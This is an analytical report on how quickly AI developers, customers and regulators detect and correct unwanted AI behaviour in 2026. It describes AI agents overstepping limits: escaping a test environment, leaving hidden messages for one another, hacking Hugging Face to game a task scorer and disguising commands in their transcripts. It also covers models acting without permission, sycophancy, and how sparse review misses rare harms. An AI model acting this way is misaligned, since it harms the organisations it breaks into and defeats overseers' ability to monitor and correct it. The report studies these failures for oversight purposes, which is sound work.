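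Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and reporting its work to users. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, and calls the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

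This case is the closest here to acquisitive behaviour. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* lists faults that include continuing without permission and relying on external tools when this was unsafe. An agent that does these things may gain more access than its task requires. But none of the reports describes the model gathering money, computing power or copies, and overstepping a limit to finish a job is different from stockpiling.

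Mint also reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy", meaning less likely to slacken when a task became difficult, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. Customers would probably pay for persistence, because a purchasing agent that gives up at the first locked supplier account is not much use. But an agent that never gives up may use somebody else's login. If the same training produces both the persistence and the overstepping, a developer that removes the overstepping may also make the model less useful, and competition will work against the correction.

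OpenAI avoided a recall because no customer had the model yet. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation. Seven weeks is about the median time a model spends at the top of Epoch's index. OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable models for part of the autumn, so the gate may not account for the whole delay.

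The delay does not seem to have left OpenAI far behind. OpenAI said GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of multistep professional work, at a fraction of the cost. Bloomberg links the cancellation to stronger safeguards and mentions documents that follow users' directions more closely. It gives no new results on unauthorised actions or honest reporting, so it is unclear how much of the problem OpenAI corrected in those seven weeks.

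In a similar case in April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o because the measured results were good, although some expert testers had doubts. Afterwards it promised to treat deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when tests on users looked good. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is consistent with that promise, but one cancellation is too little to judge how reliable the launch review has become. In addition, the reported comparisons were with the previous model, so they could miss a problem that builds up gradually from one model to the next.

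### What customers reward

Customers helped to create the sycophantic version of GPT-4o that they later helped to remove. OpenAI had added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. The group seemed to like it, and OpenAI gave this as its reason for the launch.

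Users' immediate feedback conflicted with their later feedback. A user can press thumbs-up within seconds of a flattering answer but may need several days to notice that the model agrees with everything. The same conflict would arise with the purchasing agent that hoards budgets. An office manager can rate it highly on the day the laptops arrive, while the accountant may take up to three weeks to find the idle budgets. A vendor that retrained the agent weekly on customer ratings would have reinforced the hoarding two or three times before the first complaint.

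In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu at the same time. Many users protested, some because they had grown attached to the older model's warmth. In response, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the next day to bring GPT-4o back for paying users, and it returned within days.

OpenAI had removed GPT-4o to simplify its product, not to correct a safety problem, and it had withdrawn the sycophantic April update months earlier. But users could have protested just as hard if the company had removed the model for being too agreeable. Their protests led OpenAI to restore the model in about as much time as it had needed to roll back the April update.

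OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure probably understates how many people liked the model, since free users could no longer select it and everyone else had to change a setting to do so. GPT-4o had by then been in ChatGPT for 21 months. At the average rate, the lead in Epoch's index would change about a dozen times in that period. Customers can keep using a model long after better ones appear, so a developer that wants to remove an old behaviour cannot rely on new releases alone.

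### How often business customers switch

Business customers do not seem to follow the index closely either. Anthropic published figures on its customers in November 2026, when it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which on the usual definition means that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier.

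Anthropic's revenue had grown by about 1,200% over the previous twelve months. If the two figures cover the same customers and the same period, existing customers account for about two thirds of the growth and new ones for the rest. In that case, competitive selection worked mainly by increasing use within companies that had already chosen Claude, and less by winning companies from rivals.

Retention does not count departures. If one customer in ten had left and the others had each spent ten times as much, the figure would still be 900%. It also does not show what customers bought elsewhere, since a company can pay for Claude and a rival's model in the same month. Measuring switching would require data on the same customers' purchases from several vendors over time.

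The same filing suggests that it may be getting harder for customers to leave Anthropic. By the third quarter of 2026, more than half of the customers that had spent at least $100,000 in a year used both Claude Platform and one of Anthropic's own applications, up from around 30% at the end of 2025. A company that uses both must replace both if it becomes unhappy with the model's behaviour. This weakens customers' ability to correct AI systems, but it also slows the spread of rival products.

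### Revenue growth as a measure of competitive speed

Revenue growth gives a rough idea of how fast a commercial advantage can compound. Anthropic's reported run rate (its recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $47 billion in May 2026, doubling roughly every two months.

Growth has since slowed. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, added third-quarter results. In the table, revenue for the second and third quarters comes from Financial Express, and the first-quarter figure is calculated from the half-year total in Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). The growth rates come from Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka devi halka arz öncesi güncel finansal tablolarını açıkladı* (2026), which cites CNBC, and the last two columns convert them.

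| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth on the previous quarter | Doubling time at that rate | Growth per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | 132% | 2.5 months | 0.9% |
| Second | $11.6 billion | 144% | 2.3 months | 1.0% |
| Third | $17.0 billion | 47% | 5.4 months | 0.4% |

A June forecast based on a doubling every two months would have been badly wrong by September. The selection equation holds the advantage constant, so its predictions would be wrong for the same reason over any long period in this market.

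Growth per day also overstates the selection advantage, *s*, when rivals are growing too. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 1% a day in the second quarter, so if a rival's revenue had grown by 0.6% a day, Anthropic's advantage over it would have been about 0.4% a day. The advantage could have exceeded 1% a day only if the rival's revenue was shrinking.

At that upper limit, Anthropic's business would have grown by about 55% relative to the rival's in the 44 days it took to fix the Claude routing bug everywhere. Removing a little over a third of the unwanted copies would have cancelled that gain. Over the five days of the GPT-4o episode, the relative gain would have been only 5%. If unwanted behaviour spread only as fast as the most successful AI company grew, developers who acted within weeks could keep up with it. The greater danger comes from faster routes, such as an update that reaches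 every user in two days or an instruction file that customers copy from each other.

This growth came from customers paying Anthropic for a service, so it is not evidence that the company's models behave acquisitively. Price, coding ability and available computing power could all raise revenue. Any trait that Claude models share, good or bad, would have spread as the business grew, whether or not it helped to sell them.

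Growth may still affect correction by making it more expensive to withdraw a model. Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. That is about thirteen times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company also returned to an operating loss. A developer in that position has a strong reason to keep selling a profitable model while investigating a complaint.

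The Fable 5 suspension doesn't show how strong that reason is. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter even though Fable 5, its newest model, was off the market for the last 18 days. But the company's other models stayed available, and Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days before the suspension. Withdrawing a model that thousands of companies had relied on for a year would be a much harder decision.

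## How quickly governments act

A government can force a developer to withdraw an AI system even when the developer has commercial reasons to delay. How soon the government can act depends mainly on whether an existing law gives an official that power. Officials with such powers have acted against AI services within days, while passing a new law usually takes much longer.

### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, in April 2021. The Act bans a few uses and puts duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. It sets separate duties for general-purpose models like the ones behind ChatGPT. The duties begin at different times.

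| Step | Date | Time since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Act enters into force | 1 August 2024 | 3 years 3 months |
| Duties for general-purpose models begin | 2 August 2025 | 4 years 3 months |
| Commission can enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
| High-risk duties begin for stand-alone systems | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) | 6 years 7 months |
| High-risk duties begin for AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) | 7 years 3 months |

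OpenAI launched ChatGPT nineteen months after the proposal, which had contained no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators had to add them during the negotiations.

The two postponed dates, which the Slovenian regulator AKOS lists, come from an amendment that the Commission proposed in November 2025. According to the law firm Garrigues, the Council of the EU adopted it on 29 June 2026. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the first of the original deadlines. The EU took more than three years to agree on the high-risk duties and about eight months to postpone them, although amending a law is a much smaller job than writing one.

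If a variant with an advantage of 1% a day had made up one copy in ten thousand when the Commission proposed the Act, then by the selection equation it would have made up about 94% of copies by the day the Act entered into force.

### Emergency orders

Authorities have moved much faster when they already had the power to stop a service.

| Order | Trigger | Date of order | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
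| Italy, ChatGPT | Data breach on 20 March 2023 | 30 March 2023 | 10 days |
| Italy, DeepSeek | Release of the R1 model on 20 January 2025 | 30 January 2025 | 10 days |
| Indonesia, Grok | Sexualised images, from late December 2025 | 10 January 2026 | About two weeks |
| United States, Claude Fable 5 | Report of a way around its safeguards | 12 June 2026 | At most 3 days from the model's release |

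The breach at ChatGPT exposed users' conversations and subscribers' payment information. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. Liguori and Foco (2023) report that the Garante had also found that OpenAI was not giving people the required information about how it used their data. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) records that its president issued the order alone, as an urgent measure, and that the board ratified it on 8 April. The EU's general data protection law, which had applied since 2018, gave the Garante the power to issue the order.

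OpenAI switched ChatGPT off in Italy after an emergency order from the Garante, the country's data protection authority. The Garante offered to suspend the order if the company met a list of conditions, and OpenAI restored the service on 28 April 2023. The authority did not decide the full case until November 2024, nineteen months after the order.

The Garante sent DeepSeek, a Chinese company, its first questions on 28 January 2025 and issued the order two days later, after the company replied that it did not operate in Italy. The order covered DeepSeek's own service. But DeepSeek had published R1's weights, so people in Italy could still download the model and run it themselves.

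Indonesia blocked Grok because X users were using it to turn photographs of real people into sexualised images. Malaysia followed a day later, and both countries lifted their blocks within about three weeks. Such a block applies only within the country, and anyone there can get around it with a VPN. A permanent rule in the EU took longer. The amendment that postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties also banned AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent, but the ban applies from 2 December 2026, almost eleven months after Indonesia's block.

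A national order may therefore remove only a very small share of an AI system's use. If a country accounts for 2% of a chatbot's use, blocking the chatbot there removes at most that 2%, unless the developer changes the system for everyone. The order against Fable 5 was an exception, because Anthropic responded by suspending the model worldwide.

Officials issued all four orders in response to problems that had already drawn attention. They would have no such warning if a purchasing agent quietly kept its logins.

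### Reporting deadlines

Laws that require developers to report incidents are meant to prompt officials to act. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both cover developers of "frontier" models, the largest and most capable ones.

| Rule | Ordinary deadline | If death or serious injury is imminent | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|---|
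| SB 53 | 15 days | 24 hours | The developer discovers the incident |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | 24 hours | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe it; for imminent danger, when it discovers the danger |
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm | No separate deadline | Under the code, the developer becomes aware that its model was involved |

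The EU's voluntary code of practice sets out how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the AI Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it.

New York's rule is stricter than California's. It gives developers a fifth of the time to report, and its "reasonable belief" test makes it harder for them to delay the start of that period by putting off a conclusion. But under all three rules, the time allowed to report starts only once the developer knows something, so the rules do not limit how long unwanted behaviour can go on before that. In the purchasing example, an accountant noticed the idle budgets after twenty days. New York's deadline would fall twelve days earlier than California's, but it would not shorten those twenty days.

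A case from Germany shows how long the earlier stage can be. Four security researchers found that from 11 May to 2 July 2026, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used a German wiki for software developers as a notice board. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) reports that on 7 September, 119 days after the activity began, the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI but would not say when the report arrived. OpenAI could still have reported without undue delay, depending on when it learned of the activity.

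Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, said in November that AI companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. Her staff had learned of some incidents from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). A shorter deadline would not help when a company is unaware of an incident, but a duty to look for incidents might. OpenAI proposed something similar in August, when it asked California to require monitoring of frontier models during training and testing. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wanted the monitoring to cover conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information.

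The American laws also define a reportable incident narrowly. In the text that the New York State Senate publishes, a "critical safety incident" involves one of the following:

- death or injury after someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights;
- death or injury after a developer loses control of a model;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than fifty people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage;
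- a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

An agent that hoarded budgets at forty companies would meet none of these conditions unless it also deceived its developer in that way.

Other companies may not learn much from the reports either. According to CounselStack's copy of SB 53, the reports are exempt from public records requests, and the law provides for an anonymized annual summary from January 2027. New York's first summary is due a year later. Customers who might switch off an agent after a similar failure elsewhere will usually have to learn of that failure from another source.

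### The response to the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face made the intrusion public on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents were responsible. The table counts days from OpenAI's announcement.

| Date | Official action | Days | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
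| 23 July | Two members of the US House introduce the AI Kill Switch Act | 2 | None so far; in committee on 26 November |
| 29 August | European Commission sends its first formal requests for information under the AI Act | 39 | Developers must answer |
| 9 September | A US Senate subcommittee writes to OpenAI | 50 | 16 questions, with answers due on 1 October |
| 29 September | President Trump and six technology executives sign a White House accord | 70 | Voluntary |
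| 6 November | Commission sends OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents | 108 | Asks for information |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | 118 | Depends on the court |

The August requests dealt with developers' security, outside testing and monitoring in general. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, they were the first use of powers the Commission had held for less than a month. If the breach had happened a year earlier, the Commission could not yet have used them.

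California sued OpenAI under laws that were not written for AI. Its attorney general accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and of unfair competition, and wants a judge to order it to change its practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times but had made only 27 cases public. No court has tested these claims, and the 80 cases were not necessarily all successful attacks.

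No new federal law had followed by 4 December, 136 days after the announcement. On that day, Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus in Congress on what a law should contain. One dispute, over whether federal rules should override state rules, has held up the FRONTIER Act, a bill on oversight of advanced models. One of the bill's two sponsors is rewriting it so that stricter state laws survive. The other has not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

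The intrusion was over by 13 July, so these measures can only affect later incidents. California's complaint describes one such incident, in which another OpenAI agent escaped during training on 20 September, nine days before the accord.

Some of the new rules might not cover such a breach, because it began in a test. The Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down an AI system. But the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The AI Act likewise exempts most research and testing before a product goes on sale. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* argued that the AI Act applies once a model leaves its test environment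 and affects the EU market. Some legal experts disagree, and a court may have to settle the question before the Commission can impose a penalty.

### The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma

Legal scholars call the gap between fast technical change and slow lawmaking the pacing problem. In September 2026, the three legislators who wrote the AI safety laws of California, New York and Illinois said in a statement that AI was likely to advance faster than "the current speed of government action", as quoted in KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). They asked AI companies to agree on a common pace themselves, with outside experts checking that they kept to it.

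Governments would not solve the whole problem by acting faster. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma about when to intervene. A technology is easy to change early on, but nobody knows then what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

The purchasing agent fits this description. While only three companies use it, the vendor can rewrite its instructions in an afternoon, but a little idle cash at three companies is too little evidence to justify a law. Regulators would have plenty of evidence once five thousand companies depended on it for ordering, but by then a ban would stop deliveries across the country. Even a legislature that could pass a law in a week would have to choose between acting on weak evidence and acting late.

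### Rules that apply before an incident

Supporters of regulation can answer that governments do not need to react quickly if the rules are already in place. The AI Act took more than three years to pass, but the provider of a general-purpose model released now has duties under it from the model's first day on the market. A law has to be passed only once and can then apply to every later release.

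The RAISE Act works partly in this way. Large developers will have to publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments by the time they release each new or substantially modified frontier model. They must also file a statement with a state office before operating in New York. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement mainly covers who owns the company and whom to contact. A licence like an airliner's would require a regulator to approve the model itself.

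In 2026, Illinois passed the first American law to require outside safety audits. An audit can find a habit that nobody has complained about, which emergency orders and incident reports rarely do. This makes audits better suited to detecting acquisitive behaviour, if auditors look for it. An auditor who checked only for catastrophic risks might not ask how many supplier accounts an AI purchasing agent had left open.

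The time between audits matters too. If an audit every three months were the only check on a variant with an advantage of 1% a day, each audit would have to remove at least 60% of the variant's copies to stop it from gaining share. With an advantage of 5% a day, each audit would have to remove about 99%. Auditing may also become harder. Nat Purser, whose institute supports compulsory audits for frontier developers, told the Associated Press that more powerful models are harder to oversee.

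Standing rules also depend on what their drafters foresaw, as the exemptions for testing show. Collingridge advised keeping technologies easy to change, so that people could correct mistakes they had not predicted. Requiring a working off switch follows that advice, because regulators do not need to know in advance what an agent will do wrong. But the switch helps only if the developer can still reach the copies and customers can manage without the system for a few days.

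## Agent activity, human review and the incidents of 2026

An off switch is useful only if someone notices that an agent needs to be switched off, and AI agents can now produce work faster than the people responsible for them can check it. The best measurements of this come from software development, because companies record who wrote and reviewed each change to a program. Some dates from the agent incidents of 2026 also show how long developers took to notice and stop agents that had gone far beyond their tasks.

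### Code review at one company

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues usually review before somebody merges it into the shared code.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. Output per engineer had roughly doubled by the tenth month after the announcement. By then, the company labelled about 90% of proposed changes as written by AI.

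| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed changes | Early-2025 level | 3.1 times as many |
| People acting as reviewers | Early-2025 level | 1.5 times as many |
| Changes per reviewer | Early-2025 level | 2.0 times as many |
| Changes with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Changes with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Changes with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

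If the counts and the percentages share a starting point, the number of changes that people reviewed more than doubled, but the number that nobody reviewed rose about ninefold. At the start, 11 of every 100 changes had no human reviewer. By the end, there were 310 changes for every 100 at the start, and 99 of those 310 had no human reviewer. The median reviewer also commented on a smaller share of the changes they reviewed. They still commented on about three a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

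The company merged about the same share of proposed changes as before, and the share of changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to propose a bug fix than a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they caution that the company may have labelled mainly the safer changes as AI-written. They also note that a rise in the total number of changes lowers the share of reversals if the number of reversals stays the same, and that neither measure captures outages or code that is hard to maintain.

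Reversals would be an especially poor measure of acquisitive behaviour, because people only reverse faults they notice. If an engineer merged an instruction that let a purchasing agent keep its logins, the software would still work and nobody would have a reason to remove the instruction.

Human review had become the slow part of the process. AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same author. Late in the study, the company began to send some changes through AI review and automatic approval instead of human review, which helped it keep up with its output. The company was unusually keen on AI and didn't limit engineers' use of the tools, so most companies have probably changed less.

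### Code review elsewhere

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 54,000 to 162,000 merged changes per quarter from 224 organisations with AI projects. People reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a few very active contributors accounted for it.

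People who operate fleets of agents had the lowest review rates. Someone else reviewed about half of their changes in early 2024, before the study could detect any use of AI, and less than 30% by the end. The rate fell only to about 40% among projects that were active throughout, so part of the decline came from newer projects that reviewed a smaller share of changes.

Volunteers maintain many open-source projects, and recorded review is scarce there too. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of about 33,600 agent-written changes in popular projects. Where there was discussion, agents wrote 72% of the comments. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of the merged changes that people made with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. Contributors who owned little of the code got such changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core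 members. Maintainers can read a change without leaving a record, so more review happens than these figures show, but nobody knows how much more.

### How closely users watch their agents

Code review happens after an agent finishes its work, but users can also supervise an agent while it is running. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied how they do this across millions of interactions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for permission before each action by default. New users let it run without asking in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%.

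The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users had moved from approving each action to intervening when something went wrong. This is plausible, but few interruptions were about misconduct. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical information or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive.

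Users may not scrutinize permission requests closely either. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that they approve 93% of them. Most requests are presumably harmless, so the approval rate does not show how many requests users read before approving them.

Anthropic also examined about a million individual actions by agents that customers had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, leaving about 270,000 with no visible human involvement. Only 0.8%, or about 8,000, seemed impossible to undo. People were involved in 87% of the actions in the simplest tasks but only 67% in the most complex ones. Claude itself classified the actions, and Anthropic could not see any checks that customers made afterwards.

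The low share of irreversible actions generally makes correction easier, but it helps less when an agent accumulates access it doesn't need. A company can close forty unneeded supplier accounts in an afternoon, but only if it knows they exist.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, over the previous six months, researchers intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Researchers therefore still saw some of the work on most of these tasks, but a researcher who helps an agent past an obstacle may not know what it did an hour earlier.

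By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every human workday. A researcher who did nothing but check this work would have had to review more than three hours of it every hour.

### The cost of checking every action

Suppose a company runs 1,000 purchasing agents, each taking 60 actions an hour. A person who spends one minute reviewing each action can keep up with one agent, so the company needs 1,000 reviewers on duty. If the agents work day and night and the reviewers work 40 hours a week, it has to employ about 4,200 reviewers.

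The company could instead check a random 1% of actions, which would need only ten reviewers on duty. But if an agent does something harmful in ten steps, the sample has about a 90% chance (0.99^10) of missing all ten.

| Actions checked | Reviewers on duty | Chance of missing all ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 90% |
| 5% | 50 | 60% |
| 10% | 100 | 35% |
| 20% | 200 | 11% |
| 100% | 1,000 | 0% |

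These figures assume that a reviewer who sees one of the ten steps will recognise it as part of something harmful. A single step, such as leaving a login open at the end of an order, may look ordinary. The company could instead give reviewers the complete record of 1% of sessions, which would make the pattern easier to recognise. But reviewers would then have only a 1% chance of seeing the harmful session, compared with a nearly 10% chance of seeing at least one of its steps in the random sample.

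Sampling works much better against a common trait than against a single act. If a hundred of the agents carry out the ten-step misdeed once a day, they take 1,000 harmful steps a day, and the reviewers will see about ten of them. The chance of seeing none is less than one in 20,000. If only one agent does it, the reviewers will need ten or eleven days on average to see a single step. Light sampling can therefore alert a company to a widespread habit, but it gives little protection against a habit that is still rare or an act that does serious harm the first time.

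The calculation also assumes that the agents' records are accurate, which was not entirely true in the largest incident of 2026.

### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was testing whether its agents could exploit weaknesses in software when they broke into Hugging Face in July. It ran them in a closed environment with some safeguards switched off to measure their full abilities. OpenAI later published a detailed timeline that starts two months before the break-in.

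| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a message for other agents on an internal service that supplies software packages |
| 26 May | Agents use the service to reach the internet; around this time, an internal team notices messages and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to the agents' activity, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
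| 5 July | After the service fails, responders find that agents have taken administrator control of it, and they shut it down |
| 7 July | Security tests resume with a rebuilt service |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in by an unknown attacker |
| 19 July | Another alert; OpenAI starts to stop the tests five and a half hours later |
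| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in and blocks the test completely |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes its role public |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model mainly responsible |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down another saved version from the same model family |

How long correction took depends on which conduct one counts. It took twelve days from the renewed internet access on 8 July to the block on 20 July. It took 69 days from the first message in May to the block, or 78 days if one includes the version that OpenAI found and shut down on 29 July.

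The shutdown itself took little of that time. Staff saw parts of the conduct in May, on 27 June and on 5 July without recognising how serious it was, and in early July the people in charge of incident response did not know what the messages meant. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

The repair of 5 and 6 July changed the service but not the model. OpenAI withdrew the shared password and blocked the routes the agents had used. The rebuilt service came online early on 6 July. Within two days, agents found a new way to the internet, and on that same day agents found a new way to leave each other messages. OpenAI had trained those agents while the first message board was in use. In the purchasing example, the equivalent would be to change the credentials for the supplier accounts but keep the agent that collects credentials.

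At OpenAI's request, the AI evaluator METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 took part in the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could get a passing score on tasks they could not do.

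Many of those tasks were probably impossible. No model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from that group. Removing impossible tasks should therefore make such conduct less common in tests, but it would do less to reduce the persistence that OpenAI had deliberately trained into the research model.

The investigation suggests how much work human review would take. Three researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises. Reading the messages at one minute each would have taken one person about 29 working weeks, and there were also about 1,300 long transcripts. The researchers gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

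They also found that in about 7% of the transcripts they assessed, an agent had disguised at least one action by making it look as if it had run a different command. All the cases they saw were small. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, though it may be referring to different attempts. A reviewer who relied on the transcripts alone could still have missed the disguised actions.

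### Other incidents of 2026

Few other incidents have such a complete record.

| Incident | Onset | Detection | Containment | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | 12 May (first message), 11 July (break-in) | 27 June in part, 19 July | 20 July for the test, 29 July for the last known version | 21 July |
| OpenAI's agent and Australia's Medicare statistics portal | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | By September |
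| Anthropic's three breaches | April or later | Unknown | Unknown | 30 July |
| OpenAI's September training run | 20 September | About 20 September | About 20 September | By 25 September |
| Personal data in Spain | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | By 16 September |

In the Medicare case, an OpenAI agent got past the controls on a health statistics website. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026) reports that the agent reached non-public files but that no patient records were found. Carlson's *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents* (2026) lists the case among incidents that happened during training or evaluation, along with one in which an agent altered another organisation's database.

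Anthropic's Claude models also broke into three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). If the first breach was in April, at least three months passed before the public learned of it. Constellation Research's *OpenAI: We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for safety* links to a report that the UK's AI Security Institute found 19 attempted attacks by Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

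OpenAI acted fastest in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused training on 20 September, the same day as the incident, so it probably took a day or less to notice and stop the agent. The company had expanded its monitoring over the summer and aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a possible problem being detected, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. The quick response is encouraging, but one case doesn't establish how long such incidents usually last, particularly since this one was much simpler than the July attack.

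Spain's data protection agency is investigating a case in which an AI agent allegedly logged in to a system, found a weakness and reached personal data. Townsend (2026), in *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator*, calls it the first breach of its kind reported to the agency.

More cases came to light in the autumn. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). METR and Redwood Research also reported that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during an earlier pilot review. An agent could have used one of them to hide hundreds of its actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards on its products, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

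The security company Manifold has collected 59 publicly reported incidents from July 2025 to September 2026 in which agents did harm that their operators did not intend. The median time from the first harmful action to public disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* OpenAI's announcement in July also came 70 days after the agents' first message in May. Disclosure often comes after containment, so 70 days probably overstates how long the agents remained active, but the list leaves out incidents that nobody has discovered or reported. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the cause, and without that information other developers cannot tell whether their own models have the same fault.

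In two other reported cases, how fast the agents acted mattered more than how long they kept running. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes agents that reportedly got in through another company's software in under twelve hours. In the other case, the security specialist David Kennedy said that a group of agents stole a company's data and locked its files within 14 minutes. Nobody has independently verified his account. Bureau of AI's *AI agent swarm reportedly bypassed MFA, stole data* (2026) adds that the company noticed only after about four and a half hours, when its systems began to fail. If this is accurate, the attack was over before a correction could have started, so even a one-hour correction would have come too late.

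### The training pauses

OpenAI had paused internal access to one model before it knew about the Hugging Face attack. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), staff had tried out a model trained for long tasks and found failures that the company's pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI built new tests and better monitoring before it restored limited access. OpenAI does not say how long this took. The case supports the earlier point that a release gate can miss behavior that appears only over long periods of work.

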